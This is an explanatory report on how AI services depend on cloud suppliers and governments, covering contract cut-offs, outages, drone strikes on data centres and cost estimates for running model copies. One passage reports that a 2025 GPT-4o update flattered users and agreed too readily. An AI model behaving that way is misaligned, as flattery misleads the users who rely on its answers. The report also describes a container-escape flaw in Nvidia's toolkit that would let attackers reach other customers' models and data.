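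Programmers who used Cursor had better alternatives than Anthropic's customers had found in June. They could choose another company's model in the same menu, install OpenAI's own coding extension, or buy access directly from OpenAI and enter their own key. Using their own key would not have worked for autocomplete or cloud agents, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026), and users would have had to pay OpenAI separately. OpenAI provided one-twentieth of Cursor's traffic, so its withdrawal could inconvenience the business but not shut it down.

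OpenAI did not go through with the cut-off. On 12 November it extended Cursor's access without setting a new deadline. On 2 December it announced a new agreement that covers the GPT-6 family, including Astra, with stronger protections on the use of the models and their outputs, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). SpaceX had renamed Cursor to Grok Build two days earlier. OpenAI did not explain why it changed its mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats guesses from the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted revenue before its stock-market listing and that SpaceX hoped to win OpenAI as a data-centre customer. Neither guess has been confirmed.

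OpenAI got new contract terms, so the threat may have worked as a bargaining move, whatever its original purpose. Because neither company has published the protections, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI gained much or simply backed down.

### Governments as customers

When a government is the customer, it depends on the supplier's terms. Early in 2026 the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the defence department) wanted full access to Claude. Anthropic refused because the proposed language would have allowed the department to use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Fortune (2026). The department then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which restricted military agencies and defence contractors from using its products. In June Secretary of War Pete Hegseth rejected the company's petition to change the label, and a federal court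 case was still open in mid-June.

Anthropic controlled the terms of use and gave up military business to keep them. The Pentagon could stop its own agencies from buying and could put pressure on contractors, who had to choose between its rules and Anthropic's product. But the label did not stop Anthropic from serving everyone else, and it did not get the Pentagon a version of Claude without those limits. The government had far more power as a regulator than as a buyer, since the Commerce Department's order in June reached every customer in the world.

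The export order came a few months after the label, while the dispute over the label was still going on. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell how much the June decision was a response to a jailbreak and how much it reflected the company's already bad relations with the administration.

In August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a huge scale. On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said Microsoft does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. Other services to the ministry, including cybersecurity work, continued.

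According to Smith, Microsoft relied on its own business records and did not look at the customer's content. This supports the assessment by Heim and colleagues that a cloud provider can withdraw an account far more easily than it can see what runs on it. Microsoft acted seven weeks after journalists reported what the unit was doing, and it isn't clear that the company would have found out by itself. The delay also gave the unit time to move its data. The Guardian reported that the unit did so within days of the first article and planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. Withdrawal by one provider is a weak sanction if a competitor will take the business. It would be stronger against a customer that depended on a model only one company offers.

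Events like the Israeli case also make other governments want local hardware. A foreign company decided on its own that a state's military had broken its terms, and it switched off part of the service. People who approve of that decision on human-rights grounds may be less comfortable with a foreign company having the same power over a hospital system or a tax office.

### What the contracts reserve

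Most agreements between cloud companies and developers are private, so outsiders often learn of a power in them only when there is a dispute. But the US Federal Trade Commission, the competition and consumer-protection agency, legally compelled companies in three partnerships to provide information: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. Its staff published their findings in January 2025 as *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*.

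The cloud partners had large equity stakes and some rights to a share of revenue. They also had, to varying degrees, rights to be consulted, to exercise some control and to be an exclusive supplier. The developers had promised to spend much of the investment on their investor's cloud services, so part of the money came back to the investor as sales. Some partners could see sensitive technical and business information that other companies could not. The staff worried that such terms could make it harder for developers to switch clouds and for competitors to obtain chips and engineers.

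These findings concern a cloud partner's influence over a developer more than its power to shut down the developer's models. A partner with equity in the developer loses money if the developer fails, so it has a reason not to cut off the chips. But a developer that has promised to spend its money on one cloud, and has built its software around that cloud's chips, will find it hard to leave. This gives the partner leverage in any negotiation, even without a threat to cut off access. Anthropic had two partners, so it was less exposed than a developer with one.

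The study is strong evidence that the companies wrote such rights into contracts, because the staff did not have to rely on leaks, but it is weak evidence of how the companies use those rights. The contracts it describes date from before 2025, and some terms have since changed. In October 2025, for example, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new compute.

Case reports also leave out powers that nobody uses, even if everyone involved plans around them. A developer that drops a plan because its landlord might object would not appear in them. OpenAI's right to cancel after a change of ownership became widely known when it used the clause against Cursor. The exit terms of the Colossus lease are public because SpaceX and Anthropic both wanted to sell shares and had to make disclosures to investors. Nobody can count how many similar clauses exist, so the number of known cut-offs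 can't be turned into a rate or a probability.

The known cases are also mostly contested ones. Cloud companies suspend ordinary customers for unpaid bills or security problems without anyone writing about it, and those customers may have less time and bargaining power than SpaceX had. The public record could therefore overstate how dramatic cut-offs usually are and how good the recourse usually is.

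Informal requests are probably the hardest to detect. Around the time of the Fable 5 suspension, the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). That request became public, but if a company quietly agreed to one that didn't, its customers would see only a limited release and couldn't tell whether the government had requested it or the developer had chosen it.

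## Outages, attacks and faults shared by many services

Many interruptions to AI services result from accidents or attacks rather than a decision to cut a customer off. Cloud companies prepare by keeping spare machines in separate buildings, which works well as long as the buildings don't fail at the same time. In the worst incidents of 2025 and 2026, a single cause affected several buildings at once.

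### Zones, regions and backups

AWS groups its data centres into 39 regions around the world, each with at least three availability zones (Chan, 2026, *Iran's revenge*). A zone is one or more data centres. AWS keeps a region's zones far enough apart that a local accident should affect only one, but within 100 kilometres of each other so that data can pass between them quickly.

If one data centre fails, others in its zone usually take over without customers noticing. If a whole zone fails, a customer who has spread a service over several zones can keep it running in the remaining ones, provided those have enough spare capacity. If a region fails, the customer needs machines in another region and a backup of its data there. AWS leaves customers to arrange their own remote backups, according to *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026).

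Suppose each of three zones is down 1% of the time. (Real zones do much better, but round numbers make the sums easier.) If they fail independently, all three are down together for

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 of the time, or about 32 seconds a year.

Now suppose that 5% of each zone's downtime comes from events that take out all three. Those events alone stop the service for

0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 of the time, or about 4.4 hours a year.

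The 4.4 hours of downtime from the shared event is about 500 times as long as the 32 seconds from independent zone failures. Reliability engineers call an event that takes out several zones at once a common-cause failure. A fourth zone would cut the 32 seconds to a third of a second but leave the 4.4 hours unchanged, because the shared event would take out that zone too. To reduce the 4.4 hours, the operator has to find what the zones share and separate it.

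The 5% here is invented, and the real share is hard to measure because large failures are rare. AWS publishes summaries of its most serious ones, and by July 2026 it had listed 18 since 2011, 11 of them in its Virginia region. That region is AWS's most popular, according to InfoQ (2025), so a fault there is more likely to have an impact broad enough for AWS to publish a summary.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

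The latest of those 11 failures began at 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October 2025 and lasted about 14 and a half hours. It started with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Software finds DynamoDB by looking up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address directory, and AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes how that lookup broke.

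One program regularly wrote a new list of the database's addresses. A second program, the DNS Enactor, put these lists into the directory. AWS ran three copies of the Enactor, each in a different zone, so that the work would continue if one failed. That night one Enactor was unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its list was newer than the one in use, but while it worked, another Enactor installed a much newer list. The slow Enactor then overwrote the new list with its older one. The faster Enactor had meanwhile begun a routine clean-up of very old lists, and it deleted the one the slow Enactor had just installed. This left the database's directory entry empty, and the automation could not repair it. Programmers call this kind of fault a race condition, because the result depends on the order in which two processes finish.

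Engineers found the empty entry within an hour and restored it by 2:25 am, but the failure had already affected AWS's system for renting out computers. That system keeps a short lease on each physical server and needs the database to renew it. Many leases had expired by the time the database came back, and the system tried to renew so many at once that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers restarted parts of the system and limited new requests, and customers could start new machines again at about 5:30 am.

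Many of those machines had no working network connection because of another backlog. Automatic health checks on the load balancers, which spread traffic over many machines, failed for sound equipment, removing it from service until a later check succeeded. Software that AWS had built to survive failures had started the outage and was now prolonging it. At 9:36 am engineers turned off the automatic removal, and the connection errors stopped.

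Computers that customers had started before the outage kept running. A model already loaded onto chips in Virginia could therefore have kept answering requests if the systems for logging in and storing conversations still worked. Its operator could not, however, have added machines to meet higher demand. Perplexity, an AI search service, went down, and its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, blamed AWS. AWS's account covers only its own services, so it doesn't show how many other AI products built on them failed.

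Some of the damage extended to other regions. For about an hour and a half, customers of AWS's data-analysis service worldwide could not run queries with one common type of login, because a defect sent every login check to Virginia. AWS also switched off the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the fault, which suggests that other regions were running the same flawed software.

### The drone strikes of March 2026

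Physical damage usually affects a smaller area than a software fault, but it can take far longer to repair. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American bases. At about 4:30 am Pacific time on 1 March, objects struck an AWS data centre in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire, according to an AWS update quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. AWS later confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its three zones in the country. A strike near one of its sites in Bahrain also damaged equipment.

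The third UAE zone stayed online, although the strikes indirectly affected some of its services, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*. Customers elsewhere noticed little. In the Gulf, three large banks, two payment companies and Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery app, reported outages, according to Christian. Some customers could not move to a working region because the law required them to keep their data in the country.

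AWS's early estimates of recovery time were far too optimistic. On 2 March it expected to need at least a day to restore power to the damaged Bahrain zone, according to the copy of its updates in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). More strikes followed, and in April the loss of a second zone took the whole Bahrain region offline. At the end of April, 37 services in the UAE were still disrupted. AWS had stopped billing customers there and expected recovery to take several months (Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026)).

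On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). Nearly eight months after the first Iranian strike, AWS had still not restored service in Bahrain or parts of the UAE, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026).

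Most customers avoided permanent loss by leaving early. AWS began advising customers in Bahrain to move after the March damage, and most left before the region failed in April, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026). In May, MongoDB, which runs databases for other companies on AWS, told customers who had stayed that it could neither move their Bahrain workloads nor restore them from backup (*Impaired Cluster Operations*, 2026). A developer that kept the only copy of a model's weights in one region could lose the model in the same way.

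AWS conceded that the damage exceeded what its multi-zone services could withstand. Separating zones by a few dozen kilometres protects them well against a fire but poorly against an enemy who can target all of them. In late March, Iran's Revolutionary Guard published a list of 18 companies it might attack, including American technology companies and G42, the Emirati company leading a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus. The UAE is considering spreading that campus over several sites, according to a Reuters report relayed by EnterpriseAM.

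### Shared power, software and landlords

Data centres with different owners can also fail together. On 10 July 2024 a part failed on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia, and automatic equipment kept trying to reconnect the line. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the grid, reported in January 2025 that this caused six brief voltage drops in 82 seconds. Data centres drawing about 1,500 megawatts in total, more than the capacity of any single AI site today, switched to their own backup power at almost the same time.

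One reason was that some sites had the same type of protective setting, which disconnects them from the grid after several disturbances within a minute and keeps them disconnected until staff intervene. The backup power worked, but the grid suddenly had 1,500 megawatts too much supply, and operators had to bring the voltage down. If a larger group of data centres disconnected at once, they could destabilise the grid for everyone, including themselves.

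Cloud companies also run much of the same software. In July 2025 Nvidia disclosed a flaw in its Container Toolkit, which lets containers (isolated packages of software) use Nvidia's chips. The security company Wiz had found that a malicious container could use a three-line file to break out and take control of the machine. Many AI services on competing clouds use the toolkit to run several customers' containers on one machine, so an attacker could have reached other customers' data and models. Nvidia published a fix, but each operator had to install it. A customer that had split its work between two clouds for safety could have been exposed to the same flaw on both.

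Two AI companies can also depend on the same operator's data centres. On 3 September 2026, Claude and Grok began failing within minutes of each other, at around 6:25 am Pacific time, and ChatGPT followed at 7:43. SpaceXAI blamed an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic, which rents Colossus 1 in Memphis, blamed an infrastructure problem. The Memphis outage plausibly caused both the Claude and Grok failures, but neither company has confirmed this, and SpaceXAI did not disclose what had gone wrong there, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026).

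OpenAI attributed its outage to a routing error. Some people on X suggested that users switching from Claude and Grok had overloaded ChatGPT, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. That would be a different kind of common-cause failure, in which a backup fails because too many people turn to it at once. The timing is the only public evidence for this. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud outages that day, and Cloudflare, a network company that many websites depend on, told ITPro that its services were working normally.

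This was probably the most serious AI outage of 2026, because three of the main services failed together. Ticong compared the companies' incident records in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (2026) and found that the three failures overlapped for 93 minutes. But Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed the routing error after 34 minutes and recorded a second period of errors later, so some users may have had ChatGPT back for part of the 93 minutes. Grok was down longest, for a little over three and a half hours. The suspension of Fable 5 in June lasted much longer but left Anthropic's older models running.

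Often the models keep running but users cannot reach them, as happened in two OpenAI outages where extra chips would not have helped. On 18 November 2025 a faulty configuration at an outside network supplier blocked OpenAI's websites for about three hours, while the ChatGPT phone apps and the service for software developers kept working (OpenAI, 2025). The timing matches a large outage at Cloudflare that morning. On 25 July 2026 OpenAI caused a similar problem itself, when an incompatible configuration update disrupted an internal service that handled logins and other functions for ChatGPT, Codex and its developer platform (OpenAI, 2026).

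Heavy demand is another shared cause of outages, because it affects every site that serves a model. Users filed 314,996 reports of problems with Claude on the website Downdetector in the first quarter of 2026, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* (2026), and the problems clustered around surges in demand and new model releases. Such counts are a crude measure of reliability, since they rise with the number of users even if the service is no worse. But ChatGPT's typical daily count fell by almost half in the year to April 2026, so growth does not have to make a service less reliable.

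### When the service stays up but the model has changed

Redundancy can reduce the loss of service, but it does not protect against a harmful change to the model itself. When a developer approves new weights or a new system prompt, its software distributes them to every site that serves the model, including the spare sites. The altered model still produces fluent answers, so the company's status page shows no fault.

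OpenAI made such a change by accident in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, although OpenAI's tests before the release had looked good. Users noticed within days, and OpenAI began restoring the earlier version three days after the update. A narrower change, such as a slight preference for one supplier's products, would be much harder to notice.

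A developer can protect against shared faults and attacks by releasing a change to a small group first, keeping the old weights ready and testing the model's behaviour continuously, rather than by adding spare machines. It can also compute a digital fingerprint of the weights at each site and compare it with that of the approved file. This would detect weights that an intruder had altered at one site, for example through a flaw like the one in Nvidia's toolkit, but not a harmful change that the developer had approved or one made in the system prompt.

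Some customers can ask for a fixed, dated version of a model. This gives them time to test a new version before they switch, as long as the operator actually serves the version it names.

### What the remedies cost and how they have performed

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Test so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second AI supplier | A fault at one developer | Building and testing the product on two models | Three suppliers failed together on 3 September 2026 |
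| A spare region | Loss of a zone or region | Up to twice as many machines | Helped in October 2025 and in the Gulf, with exceptions |
| Backups in another region | Permanent loss of data or weights | Storage and data transfer | Limited customers' losses in Bahrain |
| EU and UK rules for finance | Poor preparation by a supplier that many banks share | Supervision fees and compliance work | Neither large AWS incident tested them |

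A second supplier helps only if the customer has prepared the switch. Ticong suggests temporarily removing the main model from a workflow to see whether staff can finish the same task with the fallback, without waiting for new access or for an engineer. A fallback is still useful despite the September outage. On 25 July, for example, a customer could have moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. But the two suppliers should not rent data centre capacity from the same company, and customers can seldom check this because developers rarely disclose which site serves which request. Renting from several companies does not fully protect developers either. Anthropic also uses infrastructure from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Claude still failed on the morning of the September outage.

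Spare regions are expensive for AI. A service needs 50% more capacity than it uses on a normal day to survive the loss of one of three equal zones, and 100% more to survive the loss of one of two equal regions. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) puts the capital cost of that site at $12.9 billion, so an idle duplicate would cost about the same again, excluding electricity.

Developers can avoid much of this cost by using the spare chips for research and pausing that work in an emergency. Research took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, so this reserve would be large, but only if the chips suited inference and the model weights were already on site.

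The idea of a spare region has been tested better with ordinary databases than with AI. During the October 2025 outage, customers who kept live copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, although updates to and from Virginia lagged. In the Gulf, the main obstacle to using another region was often legal. In The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026), Oracle executive Cormac Watters describes a possible solution called a "digital embassy", in which a state's cloud could move to another country and remain under that state's authority. He considers this feasible now for a company with sites around the world, though banks and some other customers would need regulators' approval. Oracle would profit from selling such a service, and Watters gives no example of a country that had moved its cloud during an attack.

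Regulators have gone furthest in finance, where many banks rely on the same few cloud companies. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied since January 2025. In November 2025 the EU's financial supervisors published their first list of critical technology suppliers, which names 19 companies, including AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. Supervisors can inspect these companies and recommend changes. They can also fine a company that refuses to cooperate up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. The suppliers pay fees to fund the supervision. As a last resort, national authorities can make a bank suspend its use of a supplier. The list came out a month after the Virginia outage, and the Gulf incident took place outside the EU, so neither shows how well the rules work.

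Britain's rules also took effect in January 2025. They require critical suppliers to report incidents and test their ability to recover, but they apply to a company only after the Treasury designates it. The Treasury had not designated any companies by January 2026, when a parliamentary committee complained about this.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was on the EU's first list. If a European bank uses Claude through AWS, supervisors can examine how AWS prepares for an outage. They have no such direct power over Anthropic, so it is mostly up to the bank to check whether the model has changed.

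## What one more copy of a model costs to run

A developer's chips can hold only a limited number of copies of a model, whether the developer sells them all or keeps some in reserve for an outage. Mistral Large 4 is a convenient example because its French developer, Mistral AI, published the weights in October 2026. The first copy costs about $40 an hour to run on 16 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. The same chips can run up to 114 more copies at almost no extra cost, but any beyond that require more chips.

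These engineering estimates combine published specifications with guesses about what companies keep secret. They are useful for identifying which resource runs out first, but much less useful for working out what a particular developer pays.

### The hardware for a single copy

According to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), the model has 1.05 trillion parameters (the numbers in its weights), of which 52 billion are active for any one token. Only some are active because the model is a "mixture of experts". news.at's *Mistral Large 4* explains that it contains 128 specialised sub-networks (the experts), and that each step uses only four of them plus one that all tokens share. The other experts must stay in memory because the next token may need them. The total number of parameters therefore determines how much memory the model takes up, while the active number determines how much calculation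 it does.

At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 1,050 gigabytes (GB). An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the minimum is:

1,050 ÷ 80 = 13.1, or 14 chips.

Storing each parameter less precisely saves memory. The 4-bit version of Mistral's model is about 610 GB and needs four of Nvidia's newer B200 or B300 chips, according to Lautier's *Mistral Large 4*. Mistral's previous model has 675 billion parameters, so at one byte each it would need 675 GB, slightly more than the 640 GB in a standard node of eight H100s. This is consistent with Mistral AI's *Mistral-Large-3-675B-Instruct-2512*, which recommends H100s only for the 4-bit version.

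A single copy can run on much less. Volunteers have compressed Large 4 to about 298 GB, and it has run on one Apple desktop computer with 512 GB of memory at about 15 tokens a second, according to Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026). Lautier points out that nobody has published measurements of how much such heavy compression reduces quality.

For each token, the chips do roughly one multiplication and one addition per active parameter:

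2 × 52 billion = 104 billion operations.

(According to Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026), the October preview had 49 billion active parameters, which gives 98 billion operations per token.) An H100 can do about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second at its theoretical peak. If calculation were the only limit, one chip could produce 19,000 tokens a second.

Each conversation also needs a key-value cache (its working memory), which grows with every token by an amount that depends on the model's design. If Large 4 needs 0.1 MB per token, which is plausible for a recent model that compresses its cache, a conversation of 20,000 tokens takes up 2 GB.

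### Why the next copy is nearly free

Two standard nodes have 16 H100s and 1,280 GB of memory in total. Loading the model's weights leaves 230 GB for caches, enough for 115 conversations at once at 2 GB each. Renting the machines costs the same whether they are running one conversation or all 115.

Batching also saves time, because reading weights from memory is slow compared with calculating. If the chips ran 115 conversations separately, they would read 52 GB of weights for each token, or about 6,000 GB for one token in every conversation. In a batch, they read each expert once for all the conversations that need it, so the total can't exceed 1,050 GB.

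The saving is smaller than for a model without experts, where all 115 conversations would use the same weights. In a mixture of experts, the first few conversations mostly use different experts, so each one adds many more weights to read. If experts were chosen at random, 115 conversations would use about 97% of them at every step, and each further conversation would add little reading beyond its own cache.

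The speed at which chips read memory also limits how fast the copies run. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, gives an H100's reading speed as about 3.6 terabytes a second, enough to read its whole 80 GB about 45 times a second. The 16 full chips can therefore give each of the 115 conversations at most 45 tokens a second, or about 5,200 tokens a second in total. Producing these tokens uses less than 2% of the chips' peak calculating speed. Each chip can calculate fast enough to serve about 430 conversations at that speed, but it has memory for only seven.

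### From copies per chip to cost per hour

Dean reports that OpenAI expected to spend $5.4 billion on compute in 2024 and estimates that it used an average of 250,000 H100-equivalents. That works out to $2.47 per chip-hour. The table uses a rounded figure of $2.50 and an assumed conversation length of 20,000 tokens.

| Arrangement | Copies | Copies per chip | Cost per copy-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
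| 16 H100s, one conversation | 1 | 0.06 | $40 |
| 16 H100s, full | 115 | 7 | $0.35 |
| 72 H100s sharing one set of weights, full | 2,355 | 33 | $0.08 |

The copy counts in the two full rows are upper bounds, so their costs are lower bounds. The counts leave out the software's own memory use, the time chips take to exchange data, gaps between conversations and the work of reading users' messages. Reading a 20,000-token message takes about one second of an H100's time even at peak speed. A service that is half full on average pays twice as much per copy as a full one.

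The 72-chip row is the more optimistic of the two. It has more copies per chip because the weights take up a smaller share of the memory, but H100s in different nodes exchange data more slowly than those in the same node. The number of copies per chip can't go above 40, however many chips share the weights, because 40 caches of 2 GB would fill all of a chip's memory.

The cost of running a copy is proportional to the rental price of the chips. Dean's projection for 2026 implies a price of $0.86 per H100-equivalent hour, because newer chips provide more computing per dollar. At that price, the 35 cents would fall to 12 cents. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the full 16-chip machine costs about $2.15 per million tokens, close to the $2.10 Mistral charges for output. The match is partly luck, because Mistral uses newer chips and also has to process its customers' input, but the estimate is probably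 not wrong by a factor of a hundred.

Nvidia claims much better figures for newer hardware. It says its GB200 system, which closely links 72 chips, can run Mistral Large 3 at more than 5 million tokens a second per megawatt, with 40 tokens a second for each user. That is 125,000 streams per megawatt, or about 210 copies per chip using Dean's figure of 1.7 kilowatts for a B200 in a data centre. The chips have more memory, the model is smaller and its weights are in 4-bit form. The conversations may also have been short. Nvidia has an incentive to choose favourable conditions, so its figure is better evidence of what the hardware can do than of what a typical operator gets.

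### Training more to run for less

A developer can also make each copy cheaper to run by spending more on training. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) uses two standard approximations. For a model with N parameters (the active ones, in a mixture of experts) trained on D tokens, training takes about 6ND operations, and running the model (inference) takes about 2N operations per token. Total inference compute therefore equals training compute once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on, or 30 trillion tokens for a model trained on 10 trillion.

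A popular model can easily pass that point, so its developer may do better to train a smaller model on more data. Villalobos and Atkinson calculated that a developer could cut the compute per token to about a fifth, with no loss of performance, by using about 16 times as much compute in training. Another method, pruning, removes the least important weights and retrains the model after each round of removals. Cutting a model to 10% of its weights, at 20% a round, takes about 4.5 times the original training compute.

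A developer can also make the opposite trade, using less compute for training and more for each task, by having the model reason at length or make many attempts and keep the best one. How much training compute this replaces depends on how easily the answers can be checked. For computer programs with automatic tests, or formal mathematical proofs, Villalobos and Atkinson found that a million times more inference compute could replace about a thousandfold increase in training compute. Where answers were hard to check, the most the method could replace was a tenfold increase, which took about 28 times more inference compute.

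One prediction from 2023 was that developers would offer the public models that were cheap to run, and keep the stronger, inference-heavy versions for internal use or a few customers. This was only partly right. Developers now sell long reasoning widely, and Large 4 has low, medium and high settings. But the trade-off remains, because a chip that generates ten times as many tokens per task finishes a tenth as many tasks in the same time.

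Long reasoning also takes up memory. If each conversation grows from 20,000 tokens to 200,000, its cache grows from 2 GB to 20 GB, and the 16-chip machine holds 11 copies instead of 115. Developers therefore compete on how few tokens their models need. According to Spider's Web, Mistral says Large 4 used 47% fewer tokens per coding task than a comparable rival. If both models cost the same per token, the same chips would finish almost twice as many tasks with Large 4.

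### How many copies a whole fleet could run

Many estimates of copy numbers start from the chips that trained the model and ask how many copies those chips could run afterwards. Lautier reports that Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Grace Blackwell chips, and The Straits Times' *France’s Mistral unveils ‘Le Chonk’, its latest model in sovereign AI push* reports that the training took two months. If each chip has 192 GB of memory, like a B200, and the copies use the 4-bit version with the same 2 GB caches, the chips could hold about 75,000 copies in groups of four. In groups of 72, they could hold about 350,000, because they would store fewer duplicates of the weights.

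Most published estimates ignore memory and count only operations. If training took T seconds, the chips were doing 6ND ÷ T operations a second. Dividing by the 2N operations that each token takes gives:

tokens per second = 3D ÷ T

Model size cancels out when estimating how many tokens a second the training hardware could generate. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens over 115 days, the estimate is about 3 million tokens a second. Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used similar inputs for GPT-4, counted 10 tokens a second as one copy and got 300,000 copies.

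This method assumes that chips do as many useful operations per second running a model as training it. On Dean's assumptions, an H100 does 300 to 400 trillion per second in training. Each chip in the full 16-chip machine above does about 34 trillion when running the model, so the method would overstate the number of copies roughly tenfold for that machine. With 72 chips sharing the weights, it would overstate the number by a factor of two or three.

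Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2022 that whoever built the first human-level AI could use the computing power that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. A training run of 10^30 operations would allow this if each copy needed 10^14 operations a second, since a year has about 32 million seconds. But GPT-4's training took only about 2 × 10^25 operations, so Karnofsky's number depends on a guess that human-level AI would take vastly more compute to train and comparatively little to run.

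Such guesses explain most of the disagreement. Epoch AI has projected that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's, could be possible by 2030. If the run lasted 100 days, the chips would be doing 2.3 × 10^22 operations a second. The table divides this by three guesses at how many operations a second a copy needs, starting from Davidson's figures of 10^12 operations per token for GPT-4 and 10 tokens a second.

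| How the cost per token changes after GPT-4 | Operations per second per copy | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 10^13 | 2.3 billion |
| It grows with the square root of training compute | 10^15 | 23 million |
| It grows as fast as training compute | 10^17 | 230,000 |

The highest count is 10,000 times the lowest, with the same chips. The middle row fits the past best, since Villalobos and Atkinson found that the compute needed to run a language model once was usually close to the square root of its training compute. The middle row also matches a common estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, which some writers use as the compute needed to run one human-level copy. The top row holds only if efficiency gains cancel out all the growth in model size. If a model needed 1,000 tokens to do what a person does with one, the copies in the middle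 row would equal only 23,000 workers.

Dean accounts for memory and for a developer's other uses for its chips. In his scenario, the leading company uses just 6% of its compute in 2027 to run AI researchers, because using more would leave too few chips for their experiments. That 6% runs 300,000 copies at the start of the year and 600,000 at the end (his summary rounds the 600,000 up to about a million).

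Dean's copies are also much faster, at 430 tokens a second by the end of 2027. If he had counted 10 tokens a second as one copy, as Davidson did, his 600,000 copies would have been 26 million. An operator can run fewer copies at a higher speed, but this reduces total output. Dean calculates that 1,000 of the inference chips he imagines for 2027 could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350. The faster setup produces about a fifteenth as many tokens in total, because so few conversations share each reading of the weights.

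The figure of 440,000 copies depends on an optimistically small cache for each conversation. Dean allows 11 TB for the caches on each chip and fits 440 conversations of 20,000 tokens into it, or 25 GB each. The standard formula gives 250 GB per conversation for a model with the width and number of layers he gives, so he implicitly assumes a tenfold saving. Models with shared or compressed caches can achieve this, but without it the chips would hold a tenth as many copies.

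Dean's forecast of chip production has held up well so far. He expected chipmakers to have produced 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 20 million sold. He is much less sure how a company would divide its compute, and calls that part a best guess.

### Anthropic's 30,000 agents

In 2026 Anthropic had roughly 30,000 agents on its main internal platform. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. This figure counts the agents Anthropic was using, while the estimates above are of how many copies a developer's chips could hold. It excludes use by Anthropic's customers, and the company may have limited the number of agents to what its staff could supervise or its research budget could pay for.

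The number of agents can also differ from the number of model copies. One agent may run several streams of work at once, which makes it several copies. Another may wait an hour for a test to finish and use no chip time during the wait.

If each agent were one copy of a model like Large 4 with a 20,000-token conversation, 30,000 agents would fit on about 4,200 H100s, less than 0.4% of Anthropic's compute in December 2025. Agents tend to build up long histories, though, and at 200,000 tokens each they would need about 44,000 H100s, or nearly 4%. This matches Dean's guess that a leading company would use 4% of its compute to run AI researchers in 2026, but it is very weak evidence for the guess, because Anthropic's models may be several times larger than Large 4 and their caches could be almost any size.

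## Economic models of how many copies an owner will sell

A developer can sell only as many copies as fit on its chips, and if it has few rivals, it may earn more by running fewer copies at a higher price. A small example with invented numbers shows how training cost, price and number of copies are related. Much of the economic research on AI pricing changes one of the example's assumptions.

### One model and one seller

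A developer sells the use of a new AI model by the hour. Customers' demand is

Q = 100 − P

where P is the price in dollars of running one copy for one hour, and Q is how many million copy-hours customers buy before the model becomes obsolete. At $100 nobody buys, and each dollar off the price sells another million hours. If the model sells for a year, a million copy-hours is about 114 copies running around the clock. Each hour costs the developer $10 to provide. This marginal cost is far above the 35 cents estimated earlier for a copy on a full machine, but it keeps the sums simple. Training cost $1,500 million.

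If the developer charges its marginal cost of $10, it sells 90 million hours. Everyone who values an hour at more than it costs to provide gets one. But the $900 million of revenue only pays for running the copies, so the developer loses the whole $1,500 million it spent on training.

To break even, it has to earn the training cost from the margin on each hour:

(P − 10) × (100 − P) = 1,500

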